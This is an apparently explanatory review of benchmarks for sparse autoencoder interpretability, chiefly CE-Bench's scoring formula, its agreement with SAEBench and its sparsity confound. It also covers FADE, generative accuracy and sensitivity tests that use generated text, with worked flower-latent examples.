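Gulko and colleagues recommend using the benchmark as a lightweight filter while developing autoencoders and reporting several metrics in a final evaluation. Loosely matched stories might be good enough for a filter, provided that high-scoring autoencoders also do well on more careful tests.

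## How does CE-Bench compute a score, and what does the contrast add?

CE-Bench reduces 5,000 pairs of stories to one number per autoencoder, using only averages, differences and maxima. Gulko and colleagues find that this number agrees fairly well with SAEBench's interpretability score. When they left out parts of the formula, they found that a good share of the agreement comes from L0, which researchers can measure without contrastive stories.

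### From two stories to one number

For each story, the benchmark averages each latent's activation over all tokens. A latent that fires at 8 on one token in ten and is otherwise zero has an average of 0.8. These averages form a vector $V_1$ for the first story and $V_2$ for the second, each with one entry per latent.

The contrastive score is the largest difference between the two vectors, in either direction:

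$$C = \max_j \, \lvert V_{1,j} - V_{2,j} \rvert$$

The independence score uses the sum of the two vectors instead. It compares each latent's sum with that latent's average sum over all 5,000 pairs, written $A_j$ here, and keeps the largest gap:

$$I = \max_j \, \lvert V_{1,j} + V_{2,j} - A_j \rvert$$

The idea behind *I* is that interpretable latents respond to particular subjects, so a story about the right subject should push some latent far from its usual level. The final score is

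$$C + I - 0.25\,S$$

where *S* is the autoencoder's sparsity. Each pair of stories has its own *C* and *I*, which the benchmark presumably averages over the whole dataset.

Suppose an autoencoder has only four latents, and the stories are the angry and calm versions of the cold-soup scene. The numbers are made up:

| Latent | Angry story | Calm story | Difference | Sum | Usual sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
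| Anger | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Restaurants | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Smiling | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Full stops | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The anger latent gives a *C* of 0.7. The restaurant latent gives an *I* of 1.6, because few other stories are set in restaurants. The full-stop latent contributes nothing to either score, since it fires equally on every story. If two latents are active on an average token, *S* is 2 and the final score is 0.7 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.8.

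In this example, *C* reflects the contrast and *I* reflects the topic, as intended. But taking the maximum discards almost everything else. Gulko and colleagues expect latents for a subject's core identity to stay stable across the two stories, but *C* doesn't measure whether they do. If the restaurant latent fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in the calm story, *C* would still be 0.7.

The formula doesn't measure consistency either. An anger latent might fire on angry diners but never on angry drivers, the same defect as the flower latent that doesn't fire on orchids. For a story about an angry driver, some other latent, perhaps one for shouting or for cars, will have the largest difference and determine the score. The score therefore doesn't reflect the kind of miss that contrastive texts are meant to detect.

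CE-Bench uses the maximum score across latents because only a few latents respond strongly to any pair. Gulko and colleagues plot the scores of all latents for the computer stories, and most are close to zero. They argue that averaging over all latents would obscure the informative ones. That seems right, although most latents in any sparse autoencoder are close to zero on any short text, whether or not they are interpretable.

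### What S measures

Subtracting the sparsity term *S* makes sense if *S* is L0, because the score then penalizes autoencoders with many active latents, and people usually want sparse ones. Karvonen and colleagues list L0 as "L0 Sparsity" on their web page for SAEBench.

This reading also fits the results. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues find that a lower L0 often helps interpretability, and −*S* correlates positively with SAEBench's interpretability scores. If *S* were the share of latents that are zero, the correlation would probably be negative.

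### A gap in the description

Before taking the maximum, Gulko and colleagues apply min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value in a set from every value and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1. Gulko and colleagues don't specify which set of values they scale.

The scaling can't be done over the differences for a single pair of stories. In the restaurant example, scaling 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 against each other gives 1, 0.14, 0.57 and 0. The maximum would be 1 for every pair and every autoencoder, so *C* and *I* would be constants and only *S* would affect the ranking. But in the published results, *C* alone ranks autoencoders better than chance.

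The stated purpose of the scaling is to make latents comparable, so it may run over all 5,000 pairs for each latent separately. A latent whose difference never exceeds 0.01 would then count as much on its best pair as one whose difference reaches 100. Alternatively, the reported scores may not be scaled at all. The paper gives a contrastive score of 109.27 and an independence score of 195.90 for the computer stories, and min-max scaling can't produce numbers above 1. However, the same two values appear in an earlier version of the paper, so they may be left over from an earlier stage of the work.

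Scores based on unscaled differences may not be comparable. If a latent's encoder weights and bias are multiplied by ten and its decoder direction is divided by ten, the reconstruction and the tokens on which the latent fires stay the same, but the unscaled difference becomes ten times as large. Within one family of autoencoders, developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions. Activations can still differ in size between language models and between layers of the same model, and unscaled scores would reflect those differences.

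### Agreement with SAEBench

To validate CE-Bench, Gulko and colleagues used 48 public autoencoders that already had interpretability scores from SAEBench. The two benchmarks rank the same autoencoder higher in 872 of the 1,128 possible pairs, or 77.30%, where chance would give 50%. The Spearman correlation between their rankings is 0.708, and the Pearson correlation between their scores is 0.705.

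This is decent agreement for a test without a judge. The two benchmarks still disagree on more than one comparison in five, though some disagreement is unavoidable because SAEBench's scores are slightly noisy. The sample of 48 autoencoders is also small, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.83 for the Spearman correlation. That interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the autoencoders as independent when many are closely related.

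The choice of reference also limits what the validation can show. Gulko and colleagues call the SAEBench scores "ground truth", but a latent that misses 40% of its concept can get a perfect score on SAEBench's test. If CE-Bench penalised an autoencoder for such misses, the penalty would count as an error in the validation. High agreement is therefore evidence that CE-Bench can stand in for SAEBench's interpretability test, but not that it improves on it.

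The sample is also rather uniform. At least 46 of the 48 autoencoders were trained on layer 12 of the same small language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. Of these 46, 36 are used to compare six designs and 15 to compare three sizes, with five used in both comparisons.

### What the scores show about autoencoders

Of the six designs, the two with the highest CE-Bench scores were top-k, which keeps only the *k* largest activations, and p-anneal, which changes the sparsity penalty during training. Gulko and colleagues write that this result aligns closely with SAEBench, but the agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because Karvonen and colleagues say that automated interpretability often struggles to tell designs apart. The comparison also leaves out Matryoshka autoencoders, for lack of reference scores. These autoencoders learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time and did best on five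 of SAEBench's eight metrics.

The plots for this experiment show the final score rising with *C* and *I* and falling with *S*. The formula adds *C* and *I* and subtracts *S*, so these trends aren't evidence for the benchmark.

Among 15 autoencoders of one design, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, the wider ones scored higher. SAEBench's interpretability score also rises with width. Part of the increase may come from how the score is computed, because a maximum over 65,000 latents has more candidates than a maximum over 4,000, and the widest autoencoders in the sample also had the lowest *S*.

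Gulko and colleagues conclude that wider autoencoders are better at disentangling concepts, but the SAEBench results mostly contradict this. Karvonen and colleagues found that feature absorption, in which general latents fail to activate in specific cases, gets worse with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also did worse with width on a test of removing one concept without damaging another. A wider autoencoder can have individual latents that are easier to describe, yet separate concepts less cleanly overall.

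The remaining comparisons used another 45 autoencoders, which have no SAEBench interpretability scores to check against. At layer 12, scores were similar whether the autoencoder read the output of the attention layer, the output of the layer that contains the neurons, or the residual stream (the running total passed from layer to layer). Scores did vary with depth, and were highest at layers 10 and 15 of the six tested (0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25). The paper suggests that middle layers are the best place to look for interpretable latents.

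The earlier version, however, used a different formula, fitted to SAEBench's scores. Under that formula, layers 10 to 25 all had similarly high scores, and only layers 0 and 5 were clearly worse. The preference for middle layers appears under only one of the two formulas, so it is weak grounds for choosing which layers to study.

### How far sparsity gets by itself

Gulko and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the results for each part of their score. The counts below follow from their percentages:

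| Score | Pairs ranked as in SAEBench | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* | 734 (65.07%) | 0.433 | 0.515 |
| *I* | 800 (70.92%) | 0.569 | 0.590 |
| *C* + *I* | 791 (70.12%) | 0.554 | 0.605 |
| −*S* | 800 (70.92%) | 0.584 | 0.543 |
| *C* + *I* − *S* | 852 (75.53%) | 0.683 | 0.618 |
| *C* + *I* − 0.25 *S* | 872 (77.30%) | 0.708 | 0.705 |

Ranking the autoencoders by L0, sparsest first, matches SAEBench on 800 pairs, compared with 791 for the two story-based scores together. L0 can be measured on ordinary text, without contrastive data, and developers normally know it already. The contrastive score is the weakest of the three parts on all three measures, and adding it to *I* lowers the rank agreement slightly.

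L0 probably does so well because it varies widely in this sample. For each design and width, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders for six L0 targets from 20 to 640. If the 36 autoencoders in the design comparison are one per design and target, they form 630 pairs, and only 90 of those pairs have the same target. Comparing the autoencoders in the other 540 pairs is partly a matter of detecting which one is sparser.

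SAEBench's guide for practitioners warns that many of the benchmark's metrics correlate strongly with sparsity. It advises testing new designs at several L0 values to make sure that an apparent improvement doesn't just come from a change in sparsity. The equivalent check for CE-Bench would be to measure its agreement with SAEBench on autoencoders with similar L0. Gulko and colleagues don't report that figure, although their existing scores would be enough to calculate it.

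The results for mean pooling also point to sparsity. The team averaged the differences over all latents instead of taking the maximum, and kept the rest of the formula. Agreement fell to 70.92% of pairs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.5838 and a Pearson correlation of 0.5426, which are identical to the paper's figures for −*S* alone.

Gulko and colleagues take the drop as evidence that averaging dilutes informative latents. A likely reason for the exact match is that nearly all of the tens of thousands of latents are close to zero, so their average is negligible next to 0.25 *S*. If so, the comparison between maximum and mean in effect compares using the stories with not using them. A copying error in the table would also explain the match.

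The earlier version provides a further check because it used linear regression to predict SAEBench's scores from the parts of CE-Bench. A regression can give a tiny number a large weight, so the averages could still be useful even if they are small. But mean pooling matched SAEBench on only 71.01% of pairs, against 70.92% for a regression on sparsity (L0) alone, a difference of one pair in 1,128. The averages therefore seem to contain little information beyond L0. This is plausible because an autoencoder with more active latents will usually have a larger total difference between two stories.

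A third way to summarise the latents was to count those with scores more than one standard deviation from the mean. With the final formula, this count matched SAEBench on only 56.29% of pairs, not far above chance.

### What the stories add

Sparsity is only part of the explanation, however. Adding *C* and *I* to −*S* raises the number of matching pairs from 800 to 872, and the Spearman correlation from 0.584 to 0.708. Gulko and colleagues argue that the parts complement each other and are more reliable together than any one alone.

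Their Pearson correlations make it possible to estimate how much of this is new information. Let *X* be *C* + *I*, let *Z* be −*S*, and let *y* be the SAEBench score. The correlation between a weighted sum and *y* is

$$r(X + \alpha Z,\, y) = \frac{r_{Xy} + \alpha t\, r_{Zy}}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 t^2 + 2 \alpha t \rho}}$$

where *t* is the standard deviation of *Z* divided by that of *X*, and ρ is the correlation between *X* and *Z*. The table gives 0.6048 for *X* alone, 0.5426 for *Z* alone, 0.6176 for α = 1 and 0.7046 for α = 0.25. That leaves two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is *t* ≈ 4.8 and ρ ≈ 0.31.

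So the story-based part is only loosely related to sparsity. The partial correlation between *X* and the SAEBench score, which removes whatever *S* can predict linearly from both, is

$$\frac{0.605 - 0.31 \times 0.543}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.31^2)(1 - 0.543^2)}} \approx 0.55$$

The stories seem to contribute to the result on these 48 autoencoders, but some of that apparent contribution may come from width, which tends to raise both benchmarks' scores. The calculation also assumes that every row of the table uses the same values of *C*, *I* and *S*.

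The value of *t* is also relevant to the scaling puzzle. The six L0 targets have a standard deviation of about 217, so if *S* is the plain L0, *C* + *I* should have a standard deviation of about 45. The sum can't vary that much if *C* and *I* are both between 0 and 1. Either the team rescaled *S* as well, or the reported results use unscaled activations, as the values for the computer stories suggest.

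### What the contrast adds

The stories could be useful even if the contrast between them is not, because only *C* needs a pair of opposites. *I* depends on the sum $V_1 + V_2$, so it measures how strongly some latent responds to a subject compared with its usual level. A researcher could calculate much the same thing from one story per subject, or from encyclopedia articles.

The most direct test would be to drop *C* from the final formula and see how well *I* − 0.25 *S* does. The published table doesn't include that row, but the regressions in the earlier version come close:

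| Inputs to the regression | Pairs ranked as in SAEBench |
|---|---|
| *S* | 800 (70.92%) |
| *C* and *S* | 848 (75.18%) |
| *I* and *S* | 852 (75.53%) |
| *C*, *I* and *S* | 857 (75.98%) |

Adding the contrastive score *C* to a regression that already includes *I* and *S* gains five pairs out of 1,128, too few to distinguish from luck. *C* gains 48 pairs when added to *S* alone. But *I* gains 52, and the two together gain only 57, so *C* and *I* seem to supply mostly the same information.

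The overlap may arise because the second story can lose the topic along with the attribute. Suppose an autoencoder has a strong latent for computers, whose activation averages 5 on the Apex Computer story, 0 on the Null Device story and almost 0 on stories about other subjects. The difference between the two stories is 5, and the sum is also about 5 above its usual level. Both scores can then come from the same latent.

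This doesn't happen with every pair. For the computer stories, different latents supplied *C* and *I*. But a high *C* could still come from the contrasted attribute, the topic or any other difference between the stories.

One could separate these possibilities by pairing each first story with a second story about another subject, such as "computer" with the opposite of "elder brother", and recalculating *C*. If scores from the mismatched pairs agreed with SAEBench as well as scores from the real ones, the opposites would be contributing nothing. If agreement fell, that would be the first good evidence that the contrast matters. This control needs no new text and can reuse the averages for each story.

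### The weight and the filter

Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 by trying several values and keeping the one whose scores agreed best with SAEBench. They chose it on the same 48 autoencoders they used to report the agreement, so 77.30% is somewhat optimistic for new autoencoders. The effect is probably small, because they tuned only one weight and a weight of 1 already gives 75.53%. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the weight on half of the autoencoders and reporting the agreement on the other half.

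It is less clear whether the weight suits other language models. If *C* and *I* are unscaled, a model with activations ten times as large would have story-based scores about ten times as large but the same L0, so the sparsity term would hardly affect the total. With activations a tenth of the size, the score would depend almost entirely on L0. The 48 autoencoders are not enough to test this, because nearly all of them belong to one layer of one model.

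Karvonen and colleagues don't combine SAEBench's metrics into a single score, because any weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. CE-Bench's weight is less arbitrary because it is set to match a target, but it can still hide a trade-off. An autoencoder can make up for weak responses to the stories with a lower L0, and the total score alone doesn't show when this has happened.

Gulko and colleagues recommend CE-Bench as a lightweight filter. The obvious alternative is L0, which requires no extra computation. On the 48 autoencoders, CE-Bench gets about six more comparisons right in every hundred than L0 does. That could help a developer choose among hundreds of candidates. But sorting by L0 doesn't help when the candidates are equally sparse, and CE-Bench's performance in that case is unknown.

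CE-Bench also saves less over SAEBench than "lightweight" suggests. Karvonen and colleagues report that their interpretability test takes about nine minutes per 16,000-latent autoencoder on one consumer graphics card. CE-Bench runs the language model on a roughly similar amount of text, so most of the saving is in the judge's fees.

### Do the chosen latents describe the contrast?

Taking the maximum makes it easy to look up which latent produced a score. Gulko and colleagues did this for four stories, using an attention-layer autoencoder with 16,000 latents. They then compared those latents with their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents.

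| Subject | Score that chose the latent | Gist of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic nucleus | Contrastive | Labels related to scientific terminology |
| Digital signal | Contrastive | Numerical data or measurements |
| Elder brother | Independence | Family-related words |
| Majority | Independence | Numbers or statistical terms |

The team concludes that the descriptions align closely with the subjects. That is the right standard for the two latents chosen by the independence score, *I*, because *I* is supposed to find latents for a subject. The description "family-related words" is rather broad for the subject "elder brother", but clearly relevant.

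The contrastive score is supposed to find latents for the contrasted attribute instead. The latent chosen for "atomic nucleus" should relate to whatever separates an extreme nucleus from its opposite, such as density or stability. But its description is about scientific terminology, which is the topic. A story about the opposite of a nucleus may well contain fewer scientific terms, and that alone would be enough to make this latent stand out.

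"Digital signal" is a little harder to judge from the description. A latent for numerical data could be responding to the contrast, since a signal in its extreme form might carry a lot of precise data and its opposite might be vague. It could equally be responding to the technical vocabulary of the first story.

Four examples can't show how often this happens, especially when the paper doesn't explain how the team chose them from 5,000 pairs. The descriptions are also vague. The one for "digital signal" would fit a weather report or a football result. A larger sample would need a stricter test than whether the description is relevant to the subject. A reader who saw only the description should be able to tell which of the two stories activates the latent more, and the same latent should respond when another pair varies the same attribute in a different setting.

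## How is a single latent, or its description, tested on generated text?

The Contrastive Eval and CE-Bench each give one score to a whole autoencoder. But someone who wants to use a single latent, for example to flag harmful requests, needs to know whether it fires on harmful requests in general. One way to test this is to have a language model write new texts and count how many activate the latent. The model can base these texts on the latent's description or on existing texts that activate it, and this choice affects what a bad result means.

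### Description or examples?

The flower latent fires on roses, tulips and daisies but not on orchids or lilies. If the generator gets the description "mentions of flowers", it will write about orchids and lilies too, and the latent won't fire on those texts. The resulting low score shows that the latent and the description don't match, but not whether the description is too broad or the latent misses flowers it should detect.

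If the generator is instead given fifteen passages about roses, tulips and daisies and asked for more like them, it will probably write only about those three flowers, and the latent will get a high score. A bad description can't lower this score, because the generator isn't given one. But the test also misses the latent's failure to activate on orchids, since nothing in the examples suggests orchids.

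Using both methods on the same latent is more informative than using either alone:

| The latent fires on | Description | Score from description | Score from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roses, tulips and daisies | "Flowers" | Low | High |
| Half of roses, tulips and daisies | "Roses, tulips and daisies" | Low | Low |
| All roses, tulips and daisies | "Roses, tulips and daisies" | High | High |
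| All flowers | "Roses" | High | High |

If only the score from the description is low, a narrower description would fix it. If both scores are low and the generator wrote suitable texts, the latent itself is unreliable. Neither method reveals when a description is too narrow (the last row). To find that fault, a researcher has to collect texts that activate the latent and check whether the description covers them.

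### Writing texts from a description

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* looked for both kinds of error in GPT-4's descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8 on the test by Bills and colleagues. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. These sentences show where the description wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire, and a manual check found that over 95% of them were valid. To find activations the description misses, the researchers also searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the description.

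If *D* is the set of test texts that fit the description and *F* is the set on which the neuron fires, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap F|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap F|}{|F|}$$

In these definitions, the description is the prediction and the neuron's activation is the correct answer. Precision is therefore what Bricken and colleagues call sensitivity. Some other papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall.

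Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so on average a neuron failed to fire on about a third of the texts that fit its description, and half of the texts that activated it didn't fit. One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". The original GPT-4 scores didn't help identify the better descriptions. Their correlation with F1, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. A strong correlation was unlikely because all the original scores were above 0.8.

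With a trained linear classifier, F1 rose from 0.60 for one neuron to 0.73 for the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions. Sixteen randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so selecting neurons by description added only 0.04.

The description given to the generator may also be ambiguous. The paper's example is "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. If the generator uses the wrong reading, the neuron fails a test it should have passed.

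### FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores to measure how well a description matches a unit. Clarity is the score that uses generated text. A language model receives the description and writes texts that express the concept in varied styles, lengths and contexts. For controls, Puri and colleagues used ordinary sentences from a large dataset instead of generated ones, because telling a model to avoid the concept could bias what it writes.

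Clarity measures how well the unit's activation separates the two groups:

$$\text{Clarity} = \bigl|\, 2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1 \,\bigr|$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation on a randomly chosen concept text and $a_n$ is the activation on a randomly chosen control. Clarity is 0 if the concept text has the higher activation half the time and 1 if it always does. Because of the absolute value, neurons that represent a concept with negative activations can also score high.

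Ties are common because a latent's activation is zero on most texts. Read literally, the formula counts a tie as a loss, so a latent that never fires would get a perfect 1. The code presumably counts a tie as half a win, which is the usual convention. If so, a very sparse latent that fires on a share *s* of the concept texts and on none of the controls has *P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Its Clarity is then *s*, which is its sensitivity to texts written from its description.

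Two of the other scores, Responsiveness and Purity, use only natural sentences. Puri and colleagues take 500 of them, 50 with the highest activations and 450 with lower activations, and a language model rates whether each expresses the concept. Responsiveness applies the Clarity formula to these sentences. Purity is the average precision, which measures how close to the top the concept sentences are when all the sentences are ranked by activation. If three sentences express the concept and they rank first, second and fifth, Purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3, or 0.87. The fourth score, Faithfulness, measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

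For one latent, generated text exposes an overly broad description that natural text doesn't. The latent fires on the phrase "under someone's belt", as in "she has two wins under her belt", but its description is just "belt". Its Clarity is low because a generator asked for texts about belts writes about clothing. Its Responsiveness and Purity are high because the natural sentences with strong activations contain the word. Sentences about leather belts are rare in ordinary text, so few will be among the 450 other natural sentences.

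The table gives average scores for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Units | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Latents, 16,000 in total | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Latents, 16,000 in total | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Latents, 65,000 in total | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
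| Latents, 65,000 in total | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

New descriptions raised Clarity by 0.14 in the smaller autoencoder and by 0.17 in the larger one. The autoencoders themselves did not change, so a good part of the original shortfall came from Neuronpedia's descriptions. Some of the gain may be specific to this test, because Puri and colleagues used the test to improve the prompts that produce their descriptions.

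The cause of the rest is less clear. Puri and colleagues again suspect poor descriptions, because larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely and the differences are hard to put into words. That would also explain why latents have lower Clarity than neurons but higher Purity. But latents that fire unreliably would also lower Clarity, and a test that starts from descriptions can't separate the two explanations.

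Puri and colleagues also compared FADE with the older method of scoring a description by how well it predicts activations. Among neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top tenth by the older score had only slightly higher Clarity and Responsiveness than average, and lower Purity.

### How strongly does the latent have to fire?

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller test. A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five.

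This test is easy for a latent to pass. If the latent doesn't fire on any of the neutral sentences, it only has to fire on one of the other five. A latent that fires on only 20% of texts written from its description would pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Many neurons, by contrast, are slightly active on almost every text, so a neuron with an irrelevant description should still pass about half the time by chance.

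He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, report this pass rate along with a stricter measure called generative accuracy. They credit the measure to *SAGE* (2025), which presents an automated agent that proposes several descriptions of a latent, designs experiments to test them and revises them in light of the activations. For generative accuracy, a language model writes ten sentences from the description, and a sentence counts only if its strongest activation exceeds half of the latent's recorded maximum:

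$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, \max_{t \in s_k} f(t) > 0.5\, f_{\max} \right]$$

Here *f*(*t*) is the latent's activation on token *t* of sentence $s_k$, and $f_{\max}$ is the maximum stored on Neuronpedia. These are the results for 300 latents in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B:

| Source of descriptions | Generative accuracy | Pass rate on the five-sentence test |
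|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 21.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 71.3% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 77.3% |

The default descriptions pass the easier test for most latents, but only about a fifth of the sentences written from them activate the latent strongly. A researcher who saw only the 62.7% from the easier test could easily overrate the descriptions.

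Using a stronger model to write the descriptions nearly doubled generative accuracy. He et al. gained another six points by training a model to write them. Their model proposes six descriptions per latent, a generator writes four texts from each, and the description whose texts produce the highest activation becomes the preferred answer in training.

Generative accuracy doesn't penalise descriptions for being too narrow, however. For a latent that fires on all flowers, the description "roses" could score 100%. Training on activations may encourage such descriptions, and He and colleagues see signs of this in their results. When they let the model choose from ten candidates instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at predicting how the latent affects the model's output. He and colleagues call this a trade-off between maximising activation and capturing the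 latent's broader meaning.

The recorded maximum is also an unreliable reference. One latent's description concerns films with "Hates" in their titles. A generated sentence with three such titles produced an activation of 12.44, more than four times the recorded maximum of 2.97. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the description is good. It could equally mean that Neuronpedia's text sample contained few strong examples, in which case the threshold for this latent was too low. Packing three examples of a concept into one sentence may also produce activations that are rare in ordinary text.

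### Writing texts from examples

Tian and colleagues do not use a description. They run two million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 excerpts that activate the latent: ten with the highest activations and five sampled at random, with higher activations more likely to be chosen. Each excerpt is the activating token and the ten tokens on each side.

GPT-4.1-mini receives the excerpts with the activating tokens marked. It is instructed to keep whatever the excerpts have in common, vary the new texts only in the ways the excerpts vary, and match the excerpts' diversity. It writes all the new texts in one response because separate requests produced more repetitive texts. Sensitivity is the share of ten new texts on which the latent fires at all.

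Tian and colleagues also tried adding an automatically written description to the examples in the generator's prompt. This made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

They first applied the test to an autoencoder from the public Gemma Scope collection, with about a million latents. Most latents did well. Of the 82 mentioned earlier, which had high interpretability scores but a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, and eight didn't fire on any of the ten texts.

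Ten texts give only a rough estimate for any one latent. A latent that fires on 70% of such texts in the long run has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Some of the 82 are therefore probably better than they look, although bad luck is much less likely to explain the 23. Three of the eight latents with no hits may have failed because their generated texts began with the word that was supposed to activate the latent, which left the model no earlier context. About 30% of generated texts had five or fewer tokens before that word, and failures were more common among them.

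Sensitivity was weakly correlated with the interpretability score (0.24) and hardly at all with how often a latent fires (−0.06). Tian and colleagues also looked at latents with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most seemed interpretable when a person read the examples, so the mismatch came mainly from flaws in the interpretability score.

### Did the generator write the right texts?

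If the generated texts didn't resemble the examples, a low sensitivity would be due to the generator. Tian and colleagues tested this by showing annotators 102 texts, each next to several activating examples for a latent with a high interpretability score. Of these texts, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, 24 were real activating texts, and 16 were generated for a different latent. The annotators didn't know which was which.

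The annotators rated 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. They rated only one failed text "unrelated". They gave all 16 texts for other latents one of the two lowest ratings, so they weren't just rating everything highly. This is good evidence that most of the failures are due to the latents. The samples are small, though, and the true gap between the failed and real texts could be as wide as about 20 points. At least one of the paper's authors was an annotator.

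A latent might still respond reliably to a pattern in the examples that neither the generator nor the annotators identified. For someone using the latent, the practical result is the same, because the concept they see in the examples doesn't predict when it fires.

The opposite worry is that the generator copied the examples, which would make high scores meaningless. Tian and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that two texts share, counting only runs that end on the activating token. A generated text and a real example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for two real examples and 4.3% for two generated texts. The generator therefore repeated itself a little but rarely copied long phrases from the examples.

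### Width and the latents left out

Wider autoencoders had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity in Gemma Scope was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven autoencoder designs, including Matryoshka. The trend also held in the Gemma Scope autoencoders after adjusting for how often the latents fire.

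These averages cover only some of the latents. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in the two million tokens. They also required at least 90% of a latent's own excerpts to still activate it when cut to 21 tokens. This second rule is sensible because a latent that needs a long context would fail on short generated texts for that reason alone. But it excluded 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent autoencoders and 79% in the largest ones. The reported sensitivity of the largest autoencoders therefore describes only about a fifth of their latents, probably the simpler ones.

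The filter may matter even more for smaller autoencoders. In an appendix, Tian and colleagues list average sensitivity for Gemma-2-2B before and after applying the 90% rule. Before filtering, the average is 0.92 with 4,000 latents, 0.88 with 16,000 and between 0.78 and 0.89 with 65,000, depending on the design. After filtering, it is about 0.98 at every width. If the figures are labelled correctly, nearly all of the decline in sensitivity with width among these autoencoders comes from latents that the filter removes, and some of those may just need more context.

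Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, give a different account of what lowers sensitivity. They start from a text that activates a latent, paraphrase it and check whether the latent still fires. Their autoencoders keep only the *k* most active latents, which allowed them to vary width and *k* separately. These are the results for GPT-2 latents that they class as rare:

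| What varies | Values | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Width made almost no difference, but a larger *k* made rare latents much less reliable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to latents whose activations are barely high enough to be kept. A paraphrase changes all the activations slightly, so another latent can replace one near the cutoff. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

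Tian and colleagues found a slight trend in the other direction, with higher sensitivity in autoencoders that have more active latents. The two studies may not conflict, because they cover different latents. Huang and colleagues call a latent rare if it fires on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, whereas the average latent in a million-latent autoencoder with an L0 of 107 fires on about 0.01% of tokens. A paraphrase is also a harder test for a latent that tracks particular words, because paraphrasing may remove those words. For now, it seems safest to compare the sensitivity of autoencoders only when both their width and L0 are similar.

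### Random and close negatives

Most of these tests focus on texts that should activate the latent. A test also needs texts that shouldn't, and whether a broad description passes may depend on which of these negatives are chosen.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. They choose negative sentences by similarity instead of at random, so the negatives are close to the latent's concept and more likely to prove a bad description wrong. They find that this exposes biases in existing methods. They also propose descriptions with several components, for latents with more than one meaning, and a procedure that refines a description step by step.

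The flower latent shows why similarity matters. Suppose a test has twenty sentences. Ten activate the latent, four of them about roses and six about tulips or daisies, and the other ten don't. A judge uses a description of the latent to try to pick out the sentences that activate it. Precision is the share of the judge's picks that activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating sentences that the judge picks.

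With random negatives, the ten other sentences are about things like tax law and football. With close negatives, six are about orchids and lilies, and four are about lawns and hedges. A competent judge would get these results:

| Description | Precision, random negatives | Precision, close negatives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flowers" | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| "Roses, tulips and daisies" | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
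| "Roses" | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

With random negatives, "flowers" and the exact description both get perfect scores. Close negatives distinguish them, because a judge given "flowers" wrongly picks the six sentences about orchids and lilies. Recall depends only on the activating sentences, so it is the same with either kind of negative. The activating sentences alone are enough to show that "roses" is too narrow.

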